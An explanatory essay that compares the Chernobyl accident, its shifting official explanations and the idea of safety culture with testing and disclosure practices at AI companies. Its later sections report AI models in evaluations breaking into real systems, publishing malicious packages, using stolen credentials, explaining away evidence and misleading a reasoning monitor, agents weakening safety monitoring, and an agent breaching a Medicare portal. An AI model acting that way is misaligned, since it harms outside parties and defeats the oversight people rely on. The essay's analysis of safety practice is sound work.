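# Chernobyl as a lesson for safety culture and testing in AI labs

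## What happened at Chernobyl and how the explanation changed

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test of safety equipment destroyed the Unit 4 reactor at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear power station about 100 km north of Kiev, in Ukraine. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people from the area within about 30 km. Most later accounts draw on two International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the agency's head. *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, put most of the blame on the operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, moved much of that blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of nuclear regulation.

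Writers on AI safety cite the accident because a safety test caused it. The staff ran the test many hours late, at a power level outside the plan and with some protective systems switched off, on a reactor with a dangerous flaw that its designers had never properly explained to them. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also test powerful systems under commercial pressure, and these writers fear that the companies will fail in similar ways. Their argument is about organisations, and it depends on getting the causes of the accident right. Someone who knows only the 1986 explanation will think that reckless operators were to blame.

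People in AI also speak of a "Chernobyl moment", which is a forecast about public reaction and has little to do with why the reactor failed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV at a summit in India in February 2026 that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. He returned to the theme that June in a Guardian article, summarised in *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?* (AInauten News, 2026). *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* (Tangermann), which draws on reporting by The Economist, describes executives' fear of the opposite outcome, a disaster that turns the public against AI for good. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, warned about the accident itself. He thought AI could within a year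 cause something like a temporary blackout of power grids or financial systems, according to *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026).

### How the reactor worked

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses both graphite and water. Like other reactors, it makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms, which keeps a chain reaction going. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so the reactor uses graphite to slow them. The core was a stack of graphite blocks 7 m high and nearly 12 m across, with almost 1,700 vertical tubes running through it. Water flowed up past the fuel in the tubes and boiled, and the steam drove two turbines. At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for 1,000 MW of electricity. All power figures below are for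 heat.

Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods of neutron-absorbing material. Raising a rod speeds the reaction up, and lowering it slows the reaction down. Engineers call the balance between these effects reactivity. The reaction grows when reactivity is positive and dies away when it is negative. In a scram, or emergency shutdown, all the rods go in together.

Water also absorbs neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer because it is much less dense. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, so when water turns to steam, little slowing is lost and more neutrons remain to sustain the reaction. More steam therefore speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and still more steam. This is the positive void coefficient ("voids" are steam bubbles). It depended on the age of the fuel. According to INSAG-7, losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by 2β in a core of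 fresh fuel, but raised it by 4β to 5β in a core that had settled into normal use. The unit β is the fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Below one β of surplus reactivity, the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons and grows slowly enough to control. Above one β, it grows without them, far too fast for the control rods to keep up. In April 1986, Unit 4 had well-used fuel and only one remaining fixed absorber of the extra ones that help restrain a new core.

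At high power, heating of the fuel damped the reaction more than steam increased it. INSAG-1 put the crossover at about 20% of full power. Below that, any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

Xenon made low power even harder to manage. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. At steady high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. After a cut in power, fewer neutrons are available to destroy it, while the iodine already in the core keeps decaying into more xenon. The xenon builds up and suppresses the reaction, so the operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

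The operating reactivity margin showed how far they had gone in doing so. This margin is the control-rod capacity still in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. Under the plant's procedures, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26 and had to shut the reactor down immediately at 15. They understood the margin as a way to keep power even across a very large core, but did not know that a low margin also enlarged the void coefficient and weakened the scram. They also had no immediate reading of the margin, because a computer about 50 m from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

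The last factor was the positive scram effect, a rise in reactivity as the control rods began to move into the core to shut down the reactor. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, called the displacer, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. The displacer was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. This raised reactivity at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part, coming in from the top, could lower it.

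The effect grew with the number of rods that started from the top. In its 1991 report, which the IAEA printed as an annex to INSAG-7, a Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Steinberg cites calculations made after the accident. In these calculations, a scram cut reactivity strongly with a margin of about 30 rods, but by less than one β in the first six seconds with a margin of about 15. With a margin of seven, it added reactivity for the first eight of the 18 seconds that full insertion took.

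### The test

The test was of a backup supply for the cooling pumps, to cover the time between losing outside power and the diesel generators starting. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off, and the designers meant to use the electricity it generates as it slows down. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. This one was meant to show that a new voltage regulator could keep the supply usable for 40 to 50 seconds. The plan was to reduce the reactor's power to between 700 and 1,000 MW on its way to a maintenance shutdown, cut the steam to the turbine and take measurements. The chronology below comes from INSAG-7, mostly from the Steinberg commission's annex.

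| Time | Event | Power (MW) | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to lower power | 3,200, falling | 31 |
| 07:10 | Margin stands below the shutdown limit | 1,500 | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Kiev grid controller asks for a postponement | about 1,600 | |
| 23:10 | Power reduction resumes | falling | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:05 | Reactor reaches the planned range | 720 | |
| 00:28 | Power collapses during a switch between control systems | about 500 to 30 | |
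| 01:03 | Power steadies | 200 | |
| 01:22:30 | Computer records the state of the core | 200 | 8 |
| 01:23:04 | Steam valves close and the test begins | 200 | |
| 01:23:40 | Operator presses the scram button | 200 | |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms for high power and rapid rise | over 530 | |
| 01:24 | Operating log notes "severe shocks" | | |

The grid controller needed the electricity and asked the plant to keep the reactor at half power, where it stayed for nine hours. The collapse in power at 00:28 was more harmful than this delay, and its cause is still unknown. Xenon was building up, so the crew could raise the power again only by pulling out more control rods. They settled at 200 MW, less than a third of the planned minimum, and went ahead with the test.

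By then the water was entering the core only about 3°C below boiling, so a little extra heat would make a lot of steam. Xenon in the middle of the core had almost split the reaction into an upper and a lower half, and the positive scram effect is most harmful when this happens. Steinberg's commission thought that from about 00:30 onwards any scram, manual or automatic, would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

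For 36 seconds after the steam valves closed, the instruments showed nothing that called for action. Then the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Power shifted to the bottom of the core and climbed, and fuel channels burst. Steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover while the control rods were jammed about halfway down. Calculations reported in INSAG-1 put peak power at 100 times full power. A later account in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives a range of 140 to 400 times.

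### INSAG-1 and INSAG-7

INSAG wrote its first report, INSAG-1, in a week, based on what Soviet scientists had just told a meeting of more than 500 experts in Vienna. INSAG-1 called errors and violations of procedure the major factors in the accident, and described the crew's conduct as a "series of wilful violations". It also discussed the positive void coefficient, and warned that a report produced so fast was unlikely to be right in every detail. In its account, power started to climb at about 01:23:30 and the crew tried to shut the reactor down, but the control rods went in too late. INSAG-1 does not mention the positive scram effect, because the Soviet delegation had not mentioned it.

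When outside analysts tried to reproduce the surge, some could not match the published power history with steam alone, so they looked for another source of reactivity and found it in the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. But the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow body responsible for the reactor's science, had already examined 13 possible scenarios in 1986 and found that only the one with the rod displacers fitted the recorded data. Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that the managers of the institute and of the reactor's design bureau refused to hand over the plant's records. His commission worked instead from the evidence in the criminal case, which was radioactive and kept in a separate room at the Soviet Supreme Court.

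In INSAG-7, the group used this material to withdraw several of its earlier charges. It had written that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 MW, based on remarks by Soviet experts, but there was no such rule. It had called the fall to 30 MW an operator error, but now noted that recent reports suggested otherwise. It had also faulted the operator for ignoring a printout that showed too small a margin. Engineers at another plant had worked out the figure of eight rods only after the accident, and the group now thought the operator probably had not known the margin during the critical part of the test. It also accepted that the rules had allowed some of the disabled safeguards to be off.

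The account of the order of events also changed. Steinberg's commission found no rise in power before operators pressed the scram button and concluded that pressing it had set off the accident. INSAG was more cautious, writing that nobody knew for certain what started the surge, that steam forming as the pumps slowed probably contributed, and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". It considered the exact trigger less important than the existence of a flaw that could have destroyed the reactor and that people had known about for years.

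The larger change was in who shared responsibility. The group now also blamed a reactor design that fell well short of Soviet safety standards, poor safety analysis, operating procedures that had little basis in such analysis, and a failure to pass safety information between plants and designers. It also cited a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. Steinberg's commission noted that until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry in charge of the reactor's design.

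The group still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". When the operators could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot, when they should have stopped to have the change evaluated. They had also withdrawn the control rods so far that the scram would have been compromised even if the rods had been well designed. The group stated that it was not retracting INSAG-1, only changing the emphasis it gave to different causes.

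Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test programme and took charge that night, thought the balance had hardly shifted. He received a severe dose of radiation and then spent nearly four years in prison. In Nuclear Engineering International in September 1995, he insisted that the operator had pressed the shutdown button calmly, because the work was finished. Operators are supposed to shut down after a test, but here doing so blew up the reactor. He argued that the result would have been the same if they had cancelled the test at the last moment, and asked how a crew could have compensated for design errors that nobody had told them about.

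He also calculated how much the crew had changed the effect of steam on reactivity. They had let the margin fall from the permitted 15 rods to eight, so they had "7 rods on their conscience". By a published estimate, a change of 25 rods altered the effect by 0.5%, so seven rods would alter it by 0.14%, compared with the 2.5% to 3% already built into the core.

The instrument record and Steinberg's commission both support Dyatlov's account of the button. The commission also pointed out that an automatic power reduction could have brought an RBMK into much the same state within about an hour, without anyone making a mistake. Dyatlov's calculation is less convincing because it covers only the steam. The margin also determined how the scram would work. On the commission's figures, a scram would roughly have slowed the reaction weakly with a margin of 15 rods and sped it up with seven. The missing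 rods therefore mattered a good deal, though for a reason the crew had no way of knowing. Dyatlov's account of the change of plan somewhat helps his critics. He wrote that he chose 200 MW because it was adequate for the test, not because the reactor could go no higher. The rules allowed that level, but he still chose to depart from the written test without a review.

### The term "safety culture"

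The term "safety culture" dates from INSAG-1, which mentions it only briefly. The group wrote there that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", along with "the necessary disciplinary measures". In 1986 it was mainly a remedy for operators who broke rules. People in the industry took up the term without agreeing on what it meant, and the group settled on a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4. Safety culture is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" by which safety issues at a nuclear plant take priority over everything else and get "the attention warranted by their significance". Without the reference to nuclear plants, the same definition can apply to any organisation.

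INSAG-4 divides safety culture into two parts: the framework that an organisation's management sets up, and the way staff at every level respond to it. Staff must be alert, use judgement and habitually ask questions, not just follow good procedures mechanically. Attitudes are hard to observe, so the group proposed judging them by their visible results, such as whether safety overrides production schedules. It extended the idea to legislators, regulators, designers and researchers. A year later, in INSAG-7, it applied that wider meaning to Chernobyl and found safety culture lacking in the design, construction and regulation of Soviet reactors as much as in their operation.

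## Rushed tests and disabled safeguards

The charge of rushed testing covers several failures. A company may miss a danger because it cut a test short to meet a release date. The test itself may cause damage, or staff may switch off a safeguard because it interferes with their work. At Chernobyl, the test caused the damage. The plant had skipped it before start-up and was running it more than two years late. The crew also switched off safeguards, which counted heavily against them in 1986 but had almost no effect on the outcome.

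### A test left over from 1983

The official plan for surviving a total loss of power included running pumps from a slowing turbine. Steinberg's commission wrote in INSAG-7 that the plant should have tested this before Unit 4 began commercial operation, but the unit went into service in December 1983 without the test. Macleod (2016), in *Chernobyl*, an article for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, writes that the plant bypassed some of the commissioning tests because the unit had to start before the end of the year to meet energy production targets.

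The plant first tried the idea on Unit 3 in 1982, without success, and tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. From 1984 the written programme required staff to close off the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a large pipe breaks. From 1985 it also required them to connect four main pumps to the slowing turbine, instead of the two in earlier programmes.

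Managers treated the test as an electrical matter. According to Macleod, the two men who approved the 1986 test were the plant manager, who was a turbine specialist, and the chief engineer, who was an electrical engineer. Steinberg's commission thought it was wrong to call the test purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the protection systems. The commission thought the reactor's designers, its scientific managers and the regulator should all have approved the programme.

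It is less clear whether the rules required this. The commission found that they did not. A second Soviet group, led by Armen Abagyan, cited plant procedures that required the regulator to approve any change that could affect nuclear safety. Its report is also an annex to INSAG-7. The group included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor's design and science, who had an interest in the plant taking more of the blame. Macleod writes that the plant sent its plan to the regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as consent, but she relies largely on a book by Grigori Medvedev, and INSAG-7 contradicts other parts of her account.

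Critics also pointed out that the programme's section on safety measures was blank. Dyatlov conceded in Nuclear Engineering International that it looked that way, but explained that the measures were listed elsewhere in the programme as preparatory work. The commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test and thought the documents as a whole were sufficient to run it safely. It blamed the programme's developers for not knowing how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions. Nobody had asked people who did know to review the programme, though such a review might have caught the problem.

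### Was the crew in a hurry?

There is good evidence that the plant put electricity production first. On 25 April the crew ran the reactor for about six hours with the computed margin below 15 rods, the limit at which it had to be shut down. Steinberg's commission assumed this was deliberate. Dyatlov replied that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods, and that counting them would have brought the margin to at least 15. The commission accepted that the calculation was faulty and that the procedures gave no guidance for such a case, but still considered it a violation.

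Then the grid controller's request moved the test from the afternoon into the night. The shift that ran it came on at midnight, less than an hour and a half before the explosion. According to Macleod, its reactor operator, Leonid Toptunov, was 26 and three years out of college. A man from the previous shift stayed on to help. Dyatlov wrote that the plan was to hold the reactor at 760 MW, its power when the new shift took over, while staff took the electrical load off the turbine. Instead, apparently after a disagreement between two foremen, the crew began to lower the reactor's power, which then collapsed.

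The commission also described a system of rewards and penalties that encouraged operators to choose output over safety. It thought these incentives played a part on the night of the accident, when the crew ran into difficulties but continued out of a "long standing habit" of reaching the goal at all costs.

There is much less evidence of haste in the control room. Power steadied at 01:03, and the crew spent another 20 minutes on preparations before they began. Dyatlov described a briefing, staff going to their posts and a job that should have taken half an hour. He had good reason to make the test sound orderly, but the recorded times are consistent with his account. Demand for electricity had delayed the test rather than hurried it. The commission's remark about habit is a plausible judgement on Soviet plants in general, but it does not establish that anyone set the crew a deadline that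 night.

### The protections the crew blocked

In 1986 INSAG accused the crew of disabling three of the reactor's protections. The table lists what INSAG-7 later concluded about these three and two related ones.

| Protection | What the crew did | Allowed? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Closed it off at 14:00 on 25 April | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, according to INSAG; Steinberg's commission disagreed | None |
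| Scram when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Yes, and required at low power | None; leaving it on might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Scram on low water in the steam drums | Left the trigger at −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | No | None |
| Turbine stop on low steam pressure | Lowered the trigger slightly | Yes | None |
| Scram on high power or a rapid rise | Left it on | | Signalled three seconds after the operator pressed the button |

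INSAG later reversed its view of the turbine protection. In 1986 it had written that this trip "would have saved the reactor", but the trip worked by ordering a scram, and with the rods where they were, the reactor could not survive one. The water-level trigger had a similar problem. The level passed −600 mm at 00:34, so the correct setting would have scrammed the reactor when, according to Steinberg's commission, a scram was already dangerous.

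The emergency core cooling system is the better example of carelessness. The crew had approval to switch it off for a test, but when the grid controller postponed the test, they left it off while the reactor went on generating electricity. It was out of service for about 11 hours. Dyatlov was right that the system would have made no difference, since the explosion destroyed it and left nothing for it to cool. INSAG agreed, but still took those hours as a sign of poor safety culture and thought that disabling protections had been treated "rather lightly", both by the crew and in the procedures.

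The designers had encouraged this by leaving the operator to adjust the water-level trigger as power changed. They could have automated the adjustment, but that would sometimes have shut the reactor down when it could have kept running. The commission considered their choice typical of a preference for keeping the plant in operation.

The most important safeguard was the scram, the reactor's emergency shutdown. The crew gradually made it ineffective by withdrawing rod after rod to keep the reactor running, but nobody switched it off. No switch or alarm marked the point at which it stopped being a safeguard. Accounts that still say the crew disabled the emergency shutdown, such as Macleod's, repeat the 1986 version of events.

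### Shortened tests at AI companies

The test missing at Unit 4 in 1983 has a clear counterpart in AI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. The summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, while GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model that testers now had days to assess. One tester called the change reckless. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing versions close to the final one.

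That answer is partly convincing, because automated tests can do in hours what takes people weeks, so days of testing in 2025 are not directly comparable to months in 2023. But a source quoted by Windows Central recalled that GPT-4's testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Unless the new tools were much quicker at finding such capabilities, a test lasting days would have missed them. Windows Central also reports that OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before its safety team had run the tests. This is more direct evidence that a deadline determined how a test was run than anything known about the night at Chernobyl.

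There is little public evidence on how long companies tested the models they released in 2026, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a related problem in training. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Some staff had dismissed real faults as false alarms. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month to check them, and found problems in more than a tenth of those it was using. It had already used some flawed environments in training before the freeze.

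### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the closest AI parallel to the Chernobyl test, because in both cases the test itself caused the harm. Each was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins to real systems, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems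 during testing* (2026) discussed the two disclosures together, as raising questions about how companies secure their tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of several hundred records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from a security company to go further. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

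At both Chernobyl and Anthropic, a label made the test look safer than it was. The plant's managers thought of theirs as an electrical test and gave too little thought to the reactor. Anthropic and Irregular believed they were running a simulation, but neither checked carefully enough that it was sealed. Anthropic later admitted it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

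Anthropic deliberately ran its tests without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Later checks showed that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. In this respect, the incidents are closer to the 1986 account of Chernobyl, in which switching off protections allowed the disaster, than to what actually happened there. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. That case fits neither version of Chernobyl, because the AI system interfered with the safeguard, not the staff.

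Anthropic's explanation also changed, but it moved toward blaming the models' conduct, whereas INSAG's had moved from blaming the operators to blaming the machine. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

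Incentives may also have contributed here. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 faulty environments that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. This makes it plausible that similar faults affected the real incidents, though Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Almost everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate them.

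### Who can stop a test

*Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, puts the reader in the place of a guard who hears an argument in the control room and walks in. Some technicians want to stop the test, but Dyatlov insists on continuing. The post argues that the guard should have removed Dyatlov, even though nobody would have thanked him, because the accident would never have happened. It applies this lesson to laymen who watch AI experts take risks.

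One commenter objected that the television series about the accident had invented the quarrel, and that nothing that night had indicated a fault in the reactor. Dyatlov also remembered a quiet room. Macleod does report a quarrel, in which two operators wanted to abandon the test and Dyatlov threatened to replace one of them, but her main sources for it are Medvedev's book and a BBC drama documentary. The commenter slightly overstates the calm, since the computer recorded the water level passing −600 mm six times, but the instruments gave no warning of an explosion.

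Even if the guard had sided with the technicians, they would probably have stopped the test by pressing the same scram button, with the same result. The useful opportunities to stop came earlier, when the margin first fell below the limit or when the grid controller postponed the test. Nobody could have seen the danger at those points, so only a rule could have prompted the crew to stop, such as a requirement to shut down at 15 rods or to call off the test when its conditions changed. The plant had the shutdown rule but did not enforce it.

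Another commenter doubted that the scene applies to AI, because the field has no single control room where a desperate act could make a difference. That is true of AI development as a whole, and the post's author conceded that a better comparison was the 2020 explosion in Beirut, where officials had spent years exchanging letters about a warehouse of ammonium nitrate. But the people in charge of an individual test can stop it. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, the same day its reviewers found signs of internet access. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

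The problem in July was that nobody had been watching the tests as they ran. In each run behind the four incidents, the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterward. It has since added a monitor that blocks an attempt to break out of a test, ends the run and alerts a person. By 1990, Soviet reactor scientists had reached a similar view, writing that safety "cannot be based on instructions" and that a reactor must shut itself down when it passes a limit. If Unit 4 had shut down automatically at 15 rods, its scram would probably still have worked, though weakly.

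Unlike a rod counter, an AI monitor can be misled by the model under test. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the repetition led the monitor to accept the claim.

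## Known flaws and the gap between designers and operators

The crew at Unit 4 had no reason to look for a danger that nobody had explained to them. Operators can be unaware of a flaw because someone who knows about it hides it, because the warning they receive leaves out the part that matters, or because nobody knows about it. More openness would solve the first problem and clearer communication the second, but the third requires research. The Soviet nuclear industry had all three problems, and the comparison with AI companies is different for each.

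### What the designers knew

On 30 November 1975, an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The crew had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, as the Chernobyl crew later did. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. But in May 1976 a commission of the ministry responsible for the design called for a faster emergency shutdown to counter the reactivity added by steam. In its annex to the IAEA's INSAG-7, Steinberg's commission took this as evidence that the ministry's experts understood the design was to blame. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that experts also recommended a lower void coefficient and different control rods in 1976. The industry switched to richer fuel and added automatic controls to make the reactor steadier, but it kept the existing control rods and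 the slow shutdown.

Steinberg's commission found that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. INSAG blamed poor communication between organisations. That seems too mild, since the ministry's public explanation did not match its own experts' advice.

The designers also knew that a falling margin made steam's effect on reactivity more positive, as their institute had noted in a 1980 study. Dyatlov later asked how operators could have known of this link, wrongly assuming that the designers had not.

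Engineers discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983, during the start-up of Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania. INSAG's main text mentions only Ignalina, but according to the commission's annex the effect also appeared during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that the effect later destroyed. On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that if a reactor fell to half power, for example after one turbine was switched off, xenon would reduce the margin and distort the distribution of power, and a scram might then add reactivity. The institute expected closer analysis to reveal "other dangerous situations". On 25 April 1986 Unit 4 was at half power with one turbine disconnected.

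The chief designer's institute wrote to the plants about the scram flaw on 2 February 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation, though its introduction wrongly attributes the letter to operators at Ignalina. The mailing list included the directors of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants, so the designers did not hide the flaw from plant management. But the letter was reassuring. Yuri Cherkashov, the institute's deputy head, signed it and described the effect as "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. He wrote that it had never appeared when all the rods fell together, because some of them always started partway down. The largest rise in reactivity he reported was 0.03β, a small fraction of the 1β at which a reaction grows too fast to control.

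Cherkashov proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. He also listed possible changes to the rods. Steinberg's commission later pointed out that his limit would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. Nobody imposed the limit, changed the operating procedures or explained the matter to the operators. According to INSAG, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

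The main problem with the scram flaw was therefore that the warning was passed on badly, but the commission concluded that the designers who sent it had also never calculated how bad the consequences could be. They had measured the void coefficient only above half power, and the test took place at about 6% of full power, so even completely candid designers could not have told the crew how the reactor would behave there.

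Information from the plants also failed to reach the designers. Dyatlov wrote that operators had sometimes seen high-power alarms just after a scram and dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but the commission quotes a 1987 Kurchatov paper that makes much the same complaint about the ministry that ran the plants.

The concealment after the accident was plainly deliberate. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, told the institute's director that the reactor's design, not the operators, had caused the accident. He then wrote to the country's leaders. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Politburo had also blamed the designers that June, two months before the Soviet delegation gave a different account in Vienna. He did not know why the account had changed,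 but suspected that the ministry had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

### The 15-rod rule

The operating procedures required an immediate shutdown when the margin fell to 15 rods, and the crew broke that rule, but it was far from a clear safety limit. The section on restarting after a short shutdown required a margin of 30 to 50 rods, depending on the earlier power level. The crew was carrying out a planned shutdown, and the section on those did not mention the margin. The list of important parameters to control at every power level did not mention it either. A design document for later units at Chernobyl set the absolute limit at 10 rods.

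Operators could request the figure from the computer and wait, or they could read the depth of each partly inserted rod from a gauge, correct for the gauge's uneven scale and add up the results. Steinberg's commission thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to control such a figure directly.

INSAG found that the staff saw the margin only as a way to keep power even, and thought any arrangement of rods was safe as long as it added up to 15. But the arrangement matters, because a rod can stop a surge quickly only if its absorbing tip is already where a small movement has a large effect on the reaction.

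The rule was also flawed because it prescribed a shutdown, which would have set off the positive scram effect once the margin had fallen far enough. It therefore protected only a crew that obeyed promptly, and the procedures contained no warning of this.

INSAG still maintained that any responsible operator should avoid withdrawing almost all the rods. That criticism is fair for the hours on 25 April when the crew had a margin figure below 15 rods, but less fair for the final hour, when they probably had no figure. After the accident, the Soviet authorities doubled the shutdown limit to 30 rods and had the margin displayed in the control room.

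### Delayed disclosure at AI companies

Two incidents in 2026 led to accusations that AI companies had been slow to reveal what their systems had done. In June an OpenAI agent got into four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it used a public reporting page to make a server run its instructions. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian and TechCrunch, has the fullest timeline. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones.

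In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date the company told the police.

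| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | 18 July |
| Company found it | Mid-August | Over two months after the tip |
| Company told those affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 84 days | 81 days |

For most of this time, the companies did not know what had happened. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and almost four more to report it. Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). That leaves less than three weeks in which Anthropic could have known and said nothing. The Philadelphia police objected to the delays in both detection and reporting, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

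OpenAI's four-week delay is harder to excuse. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It eventually sent five paragraphs to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His own government was also slow. Officials read the email on 11 September, but did not alert the national cybersecurity agency until the 15th or contact OpenAI for details until the 22nd. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that also point to delays in Canberra.

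These delays are short compared with the Soviet ones. The ministry kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from plant managers for more than ten years, whereas the AI companies reported their incidents within three months. Their disclosures also led to further discoveries, which did not happen after Leningrad. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old records after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the same incident prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Outsiders cannot tell how many cases the companies have missed or withheld.

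System cards, in which developers report a model's capabilities, tests and known risks, also compare well with Soviet practice. Soviet rules required a plant's safety report to list every departure from the safety regulations in its design, and the regulator had to authorise each one. The report for Unit 4 contained no such list. Because the design officially had no violations, nobody worked out how to compensate for the ones it did have.

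By contrast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, contains some unflattering findings. The model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. But OpenAI chooses most of what goes into the card, and no regulator has to authorise each flaw.

### What developers tell businesses

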